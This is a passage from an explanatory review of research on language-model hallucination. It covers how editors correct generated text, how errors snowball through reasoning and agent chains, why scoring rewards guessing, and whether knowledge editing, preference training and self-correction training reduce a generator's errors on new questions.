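Irrelevant material also did more harm as the edits accumulated. Removing unrelated documents from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Poor search results on every pass could harm an editor's work in the same way.

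Giving the models tools to read files, write files and run code didn't help. GPT-5.4's final score was 68% with them and 72% without. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, which gave them another chance to alter text that should have stayed the same.

A safer method is to store each correction separately, then apply them all to the original text, so the model never has to copy the unchanged parts. Kai and colleagues' agent does this by tying each edit to a piece of text that occurs only once in the document. A program rejects any edit whose target is missing or ambiguous.

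## Does correcting a text change the model that wrote it?

Editing a finished text doesn't change the model that wrote it, because the model's weights stay the same. For a given set of new prompts and settings, how often the model makes false statements without an editor depends only on those weights, so this rate stays the same however good the editor is.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of the tendency, so it doesn't show whether editing is good enough in practice. It also holds only if the corrected text never gets back to the generator. A developer could train the generator on the corrections, which would change its weights, or insert them while the generator is still writing.

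### Text that the editor never sees

Someone whose chatbot has a built-in editor reads only edited answers, so a reliable editor may be all they need. Belikova and Rykov's definition of hallucination fits this view, because it treats hallucination as a property of a whole set-up, including the input, the output and the available evidence, rather than of a model. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, 10.4% of the claims that readers saw would be false, although 20% of the claims the generator wrote were still false.

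But many models produce text that no editor checks, such as hidden reasoning, notes saved to memory, instructions to other programs and messages to other AI agents. If a travel assistant gets a date wrong in its reasoning and books a flight for that date, correcting its confirmation message won't change the ticket. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 312 papers and reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and warned that reasoning errors can spread into later decisions and memory.

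*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a test in which errors passed through a four-stage chain of agents. An error began as a factual claim that could be looked up, but by the last stage it was part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain. Checking the text between agents lowered the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 points, compared with using the same tools only at the end. However, it also lowered the output's score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93.

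Errors can also persist within a single model's work. *MedBench v5* (2026) reports that clinical models made new unsupported claims hardly more often when they received incomplete, contradictory or delayed information. However, they more often kept earlier unsupported claims and reused them in later diagnostic reasoning.

A false statement in a model's notes can override what the model would otherwise have answered. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones. Pythia-2.8B, a small older model, answered 95 of the 111 questions correctly without the text. With the text, it repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials. The prompt's examples asked for answers based only on the text, so the model was partly following instructions. But a model reading its own notes may well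 repeat a falsehood in the same way.

### Correcting a model while it writes

Replacing a false sentence doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change what the model is likely to write next, because each token depends on the text before it. An editor that works during generation might therefore prevent later errors that an editor of finished text would have to find and fix one by one.

How much this helps depends on how often one error leads to another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found many such errors. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, giving the false reason that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across questions about primes, US senators and connecting flights, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as wrong when given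 them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions likely to cause this problem. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working out the answer, and GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and most on the others.

In ordinary prose, an early error may have little effect on the accuracy of what follows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, then put an error in the first sentence and had it regenerate the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across all later sentences. Longer biographies contained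 a higher proportion of errors, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o running out of facts it could recall reliably.

These results may differ because the rest of the text depended on the first error to different degrees. A model that has called the prime number 9677 composite can justify this only by giving a false factor, whereas little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth.

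*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied errors that models made on their own. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported. In an eight-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, though the larger model made fewer errors overall. Some of this clustering could occur because some parts of a subject are harder than others. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at responses with both supported and unsupported claims, but that doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

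He also used a stronger model to adjust the weaker one's word probabilities wherever the two models differed sharply. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. Intervening partway through a response can therefore help a lot, but here the stronger model directly influenced later words. Correcting one false sentence and then leaving the generator alone might help less.

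Sadi and colleagues took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the model rewrite everything after it. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the improvement can't have come mainly from the correction being true. Much of it may have come from having the model rewrite the rest. Tests of editors that work during generation should include the same control.

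Several systems already correct text before the model finishes writing. *Ever* (2023) describes one that checks and corrects each sentence before the model writes the next. A later system, Streaming-VR, avoids these pauses by having a second language model check new text while the first keeps writing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) presents a method that uses less computation to check mathematical claims, running on a CPU while the generator runs on a GPU. Factual claims are harder to check during generation, since a search may take longer than writing the next few sentences.

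Removing old errors from a model's context can also help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models doing a long series of simple steps did better when they could see fewer of their previous turns, which contained mistakes. Asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research had found that past errors caused new ones regardless of model size, but that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Current reasoning models may therefore gain less from such corrections, at least on simple tasks.

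Any benefit lasts only while the corrected text stays in the model's input, so it usually ends with the conversation. A system could save the corrected text to memory, but this would help only when the system retrieved it for a later prompt.

### Causes of hallucination

Language models hallucinate for several reasons, including missing knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its main example, which follow no pattern a model could learn. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

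Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors for a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. Let *s* be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, *m* the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* the number of examples. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and it is usually small for base models. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the examples are one-off facts, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the limit is

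0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%

The reasoning is that if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. A base model has learned that questions about birthdays are usually answered with a date, so it gives one. The limit doesn't apply to a model later trained to say "I don't know", because it no longer imitates its training data so closely.

Models also fail to use knowledge they have. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. A model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there.

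GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. By contrast, the models in Sadi and colleagues' repair test answered only two of their 111 questions correctly when asked separately, so most of those errors came from missing knowledge. Failed recall probably explains a larger share of errors in bigger models and on facts that Wikipedia covers.

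A model's context sometimes causes it to make errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model has the relevant knowledge but states something false partway through a chain of reasoning.

Scoring can encourage guessing as well. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

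*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up from 2026, shows how ordinary scoring can discourage an improvement. Four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Judging from the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions. But its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more cautious version lower.

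*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can't remove the cause, because a language model has no way to detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, provide evidence against the strong form of this claim. Just before each of ten models began its reply, they compared its score for the likeliest word that would start an answer with its score for the likeliest word that would start an abstention:

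margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some information about whether they could answer, but they still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to earlier parts of the network that push towards answering and later parts that push towards abstaining but are often too weak to reverse the decision.

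Scoring is only one influence on this balance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But changing the rewards during training can reduce wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" did so without a severe loss of performance.

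### What an editor can make up for

An editor with good evidence can correct errors caused by missing knowledge or failed recall without identifying which was the cause, since the correction is the same. An error in the middle of an argument is harder to repair, as in the answer about Homer Simpson's fingers.

An editor without suitable evidence can only remove or flag a claim. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a checker marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims for repair. The version of the system that kept the most text rewrote 913 of these, replaced 459 with wording from the sources, and deleted the other 1,642, more than half.

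An editor can also delete a guess, but it usually has no access to the generator's uncertainty, so it may not be able to tell a guess from a fact that the generator recalled reliably but a search can't confirm. Training the generator with the editor attached could even encourage guessing, because wrong guesses would barely lower the generator's score if the editor corrected most of them before scoring.

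### Testing the generator without its editor

A researcher can check whether a form of correction has changed the generator's tendency to hallucinate by testing the generator without the editor, before and after the correction. Each question should start a new conversation, with no search or saved memory, so that corrected text can't reach the model through its input. The test needs several kinds of question, because an improvement means something different for each.

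| Questions | What fewer errors would suggest |
|---|---|
| Facts the editor had corrected | The generator learned those facts |
| Other facts on the same subjects | It became more reliable on those subjects |
| Facts on other subjects | It became more reliable in general |
| Questions with no known answer | It became more willing to abstain |

The researcher should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described people and things correctly in 38.8% of responses, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama abstained on the remaining 31.2%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5%. If a correction method turned a model like Gemma into one like Llama, its error rate would roughly halve without the model learning any new facts, although its tendency to hallucinate would still have changed.

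However, a model that abstains more often isn't always showing better judgement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models using the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The abstention rate therefore depended on the wording and hardly at all on the penalty for an error. A researcher should try several thresholds and check whether the model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

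The test also has to be large enough. With 1,000 questions in each run and an error rate near 20%, two independent runs can easily differ by 3.5 percentage points by chance. Using the same questions before and after makes smaller changes detectable. If the editor has only rewritten finished answers, any difference should be due to chance, so the test is most useful when someone has also used the corrections to change the generator's weights.

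## Do corrections used as training carry over to new questions?

Training a generator on corrections can reduce its false statements on new questions, but the reduction varies widely, and part of it often comes from the generator writing less. A generator that makes fewer errors may have learned the corrected facts, become more cautious about claims it would probably get wrong, or become more accurate in general.

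### Writing one fact into the weights

The most direct way to put a correction into a generator is to change its weights so that it answers one question differently, which researchers call knowledge editing. For example, a model might name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, though Jakub Pachocki has since replaced him. A method called ROME finds the part of the network that contributes most to recalling facts about OpenAI and makes a small change there. Other methods briefly retrain a single layer on the new answer.

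Older tests made these methods look better at correcting hallucinations than they are, because the models could already answer many of the questions correctly. Before any edit, Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common datasets. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore built HalluEditBench entirely from questions that models had got wrong. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, put them to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and kept about 2,000 wrong answers from each. The questions cover nine domains, including geography, health and business.

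They then tried seven editing methods and tested each edit in five ways.

| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | The corrected answer |
| Generalisation | Is Jakub Pachocki OpenAI's chief scientist? | An answer that agrees with the correction |
| Portability | Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | An answer that follows from the correction |
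| Locality | Who is OpenAI's chief executive? | The same answer as before |
| Robustness | The user repeatedly says the new answer is wrong | The model keeps to the correction |

FT-M, which retrains one layer, scored almost 100% on the older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the hallucinations by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The two most effective methods, ICE and GRACE, do not change the original weights. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE keeps corrections in a separate store that the model reads as it runs.

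A successful edit seldom helped with other questions about the same fact. The generalisation test included rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions, such as which company has Pachocki as its chief scientist. Every method except ICE raised scores on these questions only slightly or lowered them. GRACE lowered them for every type of question, although it performed best on the original wording.

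Most methods also lowered accuracy on questions that required further reasoning from the corrected fact, and ICE raised it only marginally. Before editing, the models had answered some of these multi-step questions correctly despite getting the question about the fact itself wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers separately. If so, correcting one answer does not correct the others.

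On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every editing method except FT-M and ICE also changed the answers to more than 60% of the unrelated questions. Some of those answers may have been wrong before the edits, so the figure doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost.

These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the results suggest that editing weights mostly teaches a model to answer one question, often in one wording. ICE's corrections carried over best, but they work only while they are in the prompt.

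### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training uses many corrections at once. It takes an original answer and a better one, and trains the model to favour the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *q* be the question, *x* the original answer and *y* the corrected one. *P* is the probability that the model gives an answer now, and *P*₀ the probability before training:

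margin = ln[*P*(*y* | *q*) / *P*(*x* | *q*)] − ln[*P*₀(*y* | *q*) / *P*₀(*x* | *q*)]

loss = −ln σ(β × margin), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training makes the loss smaller, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

Suppose a model initially gives Messi's birthday as 12 June with probability 0.6 and as 24 June with probability 0.3. The margin starts at zero and the loss at 0.69. If training lowers the wrong date to 0.25 and raises the right one to 0.5, then with β set to 1,

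margin = ln(0.5 / 0.25) − ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 1.39

loss = −ln σ(1.39) = 0.22

But the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the wrong date fell to 0.1 and the right one to 0.2, the loss would also be 0.22, even though the right answer had become less likely. The remaining probability of 0.7 could go to "I don't know" or to other wrong dates. The same training can therefore teach a fact, make a model more cautious or cause new errors.

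Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, adapted DPO to reduce factual errors, as F-DPO. They started with an existing collection of answer pairs, in which the preferred answer is sometimes fluent but false. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and they reversed the preference in any pair that favoured a hallucinated answer over a factual one. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle mistakes.

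The final set has 45,000 pairs, and 20,000 of them contrast a factual answer with a hallucinated one. For these, F-DPO subtracts a penalty, usually 100, from the margin between the two answers. The loss then stays high even when the model already favours the factual answer, so training keeps widening that margin.

The next table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated as hallucinated before and after training. The held-out prompts come from the same collection as the training data. AlpacaEval is a separate set of 805 general instructions.

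| Model | Held-out, before | Held-out, after | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 22.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

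On the held-out prompts, the average rate fell by almost half, though Gemma 2 2B got worse. On AlpacaEval it fell by only about a tenth, and three models got slightly worse. The AlpacaEval rates started low, which left less room for improvement, but Qwen3 8B's fivefold reduction clearly didn't carry over.

The held-out scores also seem to measure more than factuality. When one prompt asked for help breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave one model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1 out of 10, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of the apparent fall in hallucinations may therefore come from more refusals. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, although its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample (correlation 0.8).

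TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gives better evidence of transfer. After F-DPO, Qwen2.5 14B answered 58.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 50.0%, while ordinary DPO lowered its score to 47.2%. Scoring doesn't require a judge, and a model can't raise its score by abstaining. But the model's training data may well include both the misconceptions and their corrections, so the gain doesn't show that F-DPO helps with obscure facts.

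F-DPO did little harm to helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, six of the seven models kept or slightly improved their scores. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%.

How much the planted errors contributed is unclear, because Chaduvula and colleagues didn't train a version without them.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The errors can instead come from a generator's own answers. In *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered each question several times, and a detector called ANAH-v2 labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected answer. Even the preferred answer usually contained errors, so Mask-DPO ignores its incorrect sentences during training, along with the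 correct sentences in the rejected answer.

The training set had 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and the test set had 177 questions on other topics. After training, the model's share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5% without an editor. Training that didn't ignore any sentences raised it to 68.4%. However, ANAH-v2 was used both to choose the training pairs and to grade these answers. On the same test, FActScore rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, which weren't in the training set, it rose from 30.3% to 39.4%.

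Training on more topics helped, even with the same number of questions. One question on each of the 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

Gu and colleagues also split the training topics into those nearest to the test topics and those farthest from them, measuring closeness by the model's internal representations. Training on the near group gave 73.4%, and training on the far group gave 68.9%. They think this suggests that the model stores topics in a kind of network, so correcting one topic also changes its neighbours. But the far group produced about four fifths of the near group's improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from a change in how the model answers questions in general.

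The source of the preferred answers made a large difference. In one variation, the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one. The preferred answers should have been more accurate, but after training, the share of true sentences in the model's test answers fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. The number of true sentences rose from 461 to 877, and the number of false ones rose from 476 to 1,347.

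Gu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the harm. Another possibility is that the model learned to write in as much detail as if it had read a document, even when it had none. Training a generator on an editor's output could cause similar harm, because an edited answer also contains information that the generator lacked. Training on an answer with one corrected date may do less harm than training on a whole answer written from a document, but neither Mask-DPO nor F-DPO tested answers that an editor had corrected.

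### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

A model can raise its share of correct facts by adding true ones or by leaving out false ones. To show how Mask-DPO did it, the table gives the average number of facts per answer, as counted by FActScore.

| Test | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 5.95 | 5.90 | 21.29 | 18.59 |
| Biographies | 16.83 | 12.16 | 31.57 | 15.24 |

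Neither test shows a gain in correct facts. In the biographies, the model dropped about half of its incorrect facts and more than a quarter of its correct ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had a similar FActScore (40.5%) without this training and gave almost twice as many correct facts.

Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's knowledge and not just its choice of answers. They had each model answer every question up to 256 times and kept the best answer. The trained model still led, 94.1% to 81.0%. An earlier study of mathematical reasoning had found that such gaps close as the number of attempts grows. But the score is again the share of sentences that are correct, so a model could also keep its lead by leaving out doubtful claims.

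Rewards can encourage this caution more directly. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave Qwen3 models a reward of one if the whole output passed a factual check against retrieved documents, and zero otherwise. Hallucinations in open-ended writing fell by 39.3%. On short questions, the models learned to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer.

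*PretrainRL* (2026) argues that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its hallucinations. That seems too harsh, since someone who reads "I don't know" is better off than someone who reads a false date. But the model will be less useful if it also withholds answers it would have got right.

*PretrainRL* instead uses reinforcement learning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to try to strengthen rare facts. If a model reads that brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it reads that brand B's are blue, it may learn to associate shoes of any brand with red. The method is meant to make the rare fact more probable without disturbing the common one.

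### Corrections during pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a document. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had the model write the next 128 tokens instead. A stronger model then judged candidate continuations, which could include the original text, a rewritten version of it, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. The main experiments used DPO to train the model to favour the best candidate over the worst.

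This resembles training on corrected text, but the rewrites correct safety problems, not factual errors. The rewriter learned to make unsafe passages safe and to copy the rest unchanged. A Llama model also deliberately corrupted original passages, but these corrupted texts were used to train a judge that picks the better of two continuations. The factuality experiments used neither the rewriter nor that judge.

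GPT-OSS-120B scored the factuality of each attempt against the original text, giving 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. Training combined this score with one for overall quality. The generator was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already had ordinary pretraining. With this training, its average on a group of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, while further ordinary pretraining raised it only to 44.0.

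GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of those tests. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, the model improved from 22.4% to 27.7%. Its average on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 47.6 to 50.5, so the training doesn't seem to have harmed its other abilities. But these scores don't count the correct facts in a text, so vaguer writing could explain part of the factuality gain.

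The safety experiments give some idea of what training on corrected text can do. Tan and colleagues found that pretraining a model from scratch to predict rewritten passages raised its safety score from 85.2 to 96.7. The rewrites were less useful for a model that could already write well. Choosing among the original text and 16 of that model's own attempts gave a score of 91.1, and adding rewrites to the candidates lowered the score to 88.9.

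Factual corrections would probably carry over less well than safety rewrites. A model can learn a general way to continue an unsafe passage safely, but learning one person's correct birthday doesn't help it with anyone else's. The safety scores also show that a single measure can mislead. One model, trained on its own attempts with no judge, scored 99.5 for safety even though it had collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words.

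### Teaching a generator to correct itself

A developer can also train the generator to edit its own answers, most obviously by using wrong answers followed by right ones as training data. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* before developing their own method, SCoRe. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved after each kind of training. In the first test, it repaired programs written by another model, PaLM 2. In the second, it wrote its own programs for HumanEval, a set of new problems, and then had a chance to revise them.

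| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

Training on pairs made Gemini much better at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but afterwards its revisions of its own programs did more harm than good. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the trained model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own new mistakes. Kumar and colleagues explain that training changes which mistakes a model makes, so the fixed examples no longer match the mistakes it needs to correct.

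Some training pairs were added in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. With these pairs, the model never made a right answer wrong on the mathematics problems, but it also never corrected a wrong one.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, so the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The reward for the second attempt is

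*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

If α is 2, the model gets 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing to correct a wrong one, and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. Without this bonus, a model can score just as highly by giving its best answer first and never revising it. An earlier training stage also improves second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's.

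First attempts show whether SCoRe changed the model's underlying tendency to err. On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. On mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's first attempts improved from 52.6% to 60.0%. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a single attempt, with no correction, first attempts reached 61.8%. The gain therefore seems to come from practice at solving problems rather than from learning to correct answers. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, also reports better first attempts after training in self-correction, perhaps for the same reason.

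Planting errors in a model's reasoning could teach self-correction with less compute. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using small models on four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They left 80% of the worked solutions intact and planted one to four errors in each of the others. After each error, they added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

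On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural errors, meaning those made by a version trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it detected 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. It often flagged an error and then repeated the wrong step. Training with planted errors raised accuracy on new multiplication problems by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the three models gained about ten points and the third did not improve.

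Unrealistic errors can't be the whole explanation. On multiplication, the method for planting errors could reproduce more than 95% of the natural ones exactly, but the planted errors appeared in different contexts. A model makes a natural error at a point where it assigns the highest probability to the wrong step, so it will probably accept that step when it checks. A planted error can fall anywhere, including places where the model would have got the step right. An editor such as PURR has an advantage because it can compare the text with evidence.

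Later research mostly trains models on their own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods and concludes that feedback on results is what makes self-correction work. Models rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one during ordinary reinforcement learning, so they have few successful corrections to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) creates more examples by pairing a model's separate attempts at the same problem.

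*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the DPO objective to single steps of reasoning. Just after a wrong step, it trains the model to favour a continuation that corrects the error over one that builds on it. This could help with answers like the one about Homer Simpson's fingers, where the conclusion depended on an earlier mistake.

Most of this work uses mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check each attempt. Such training might help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.
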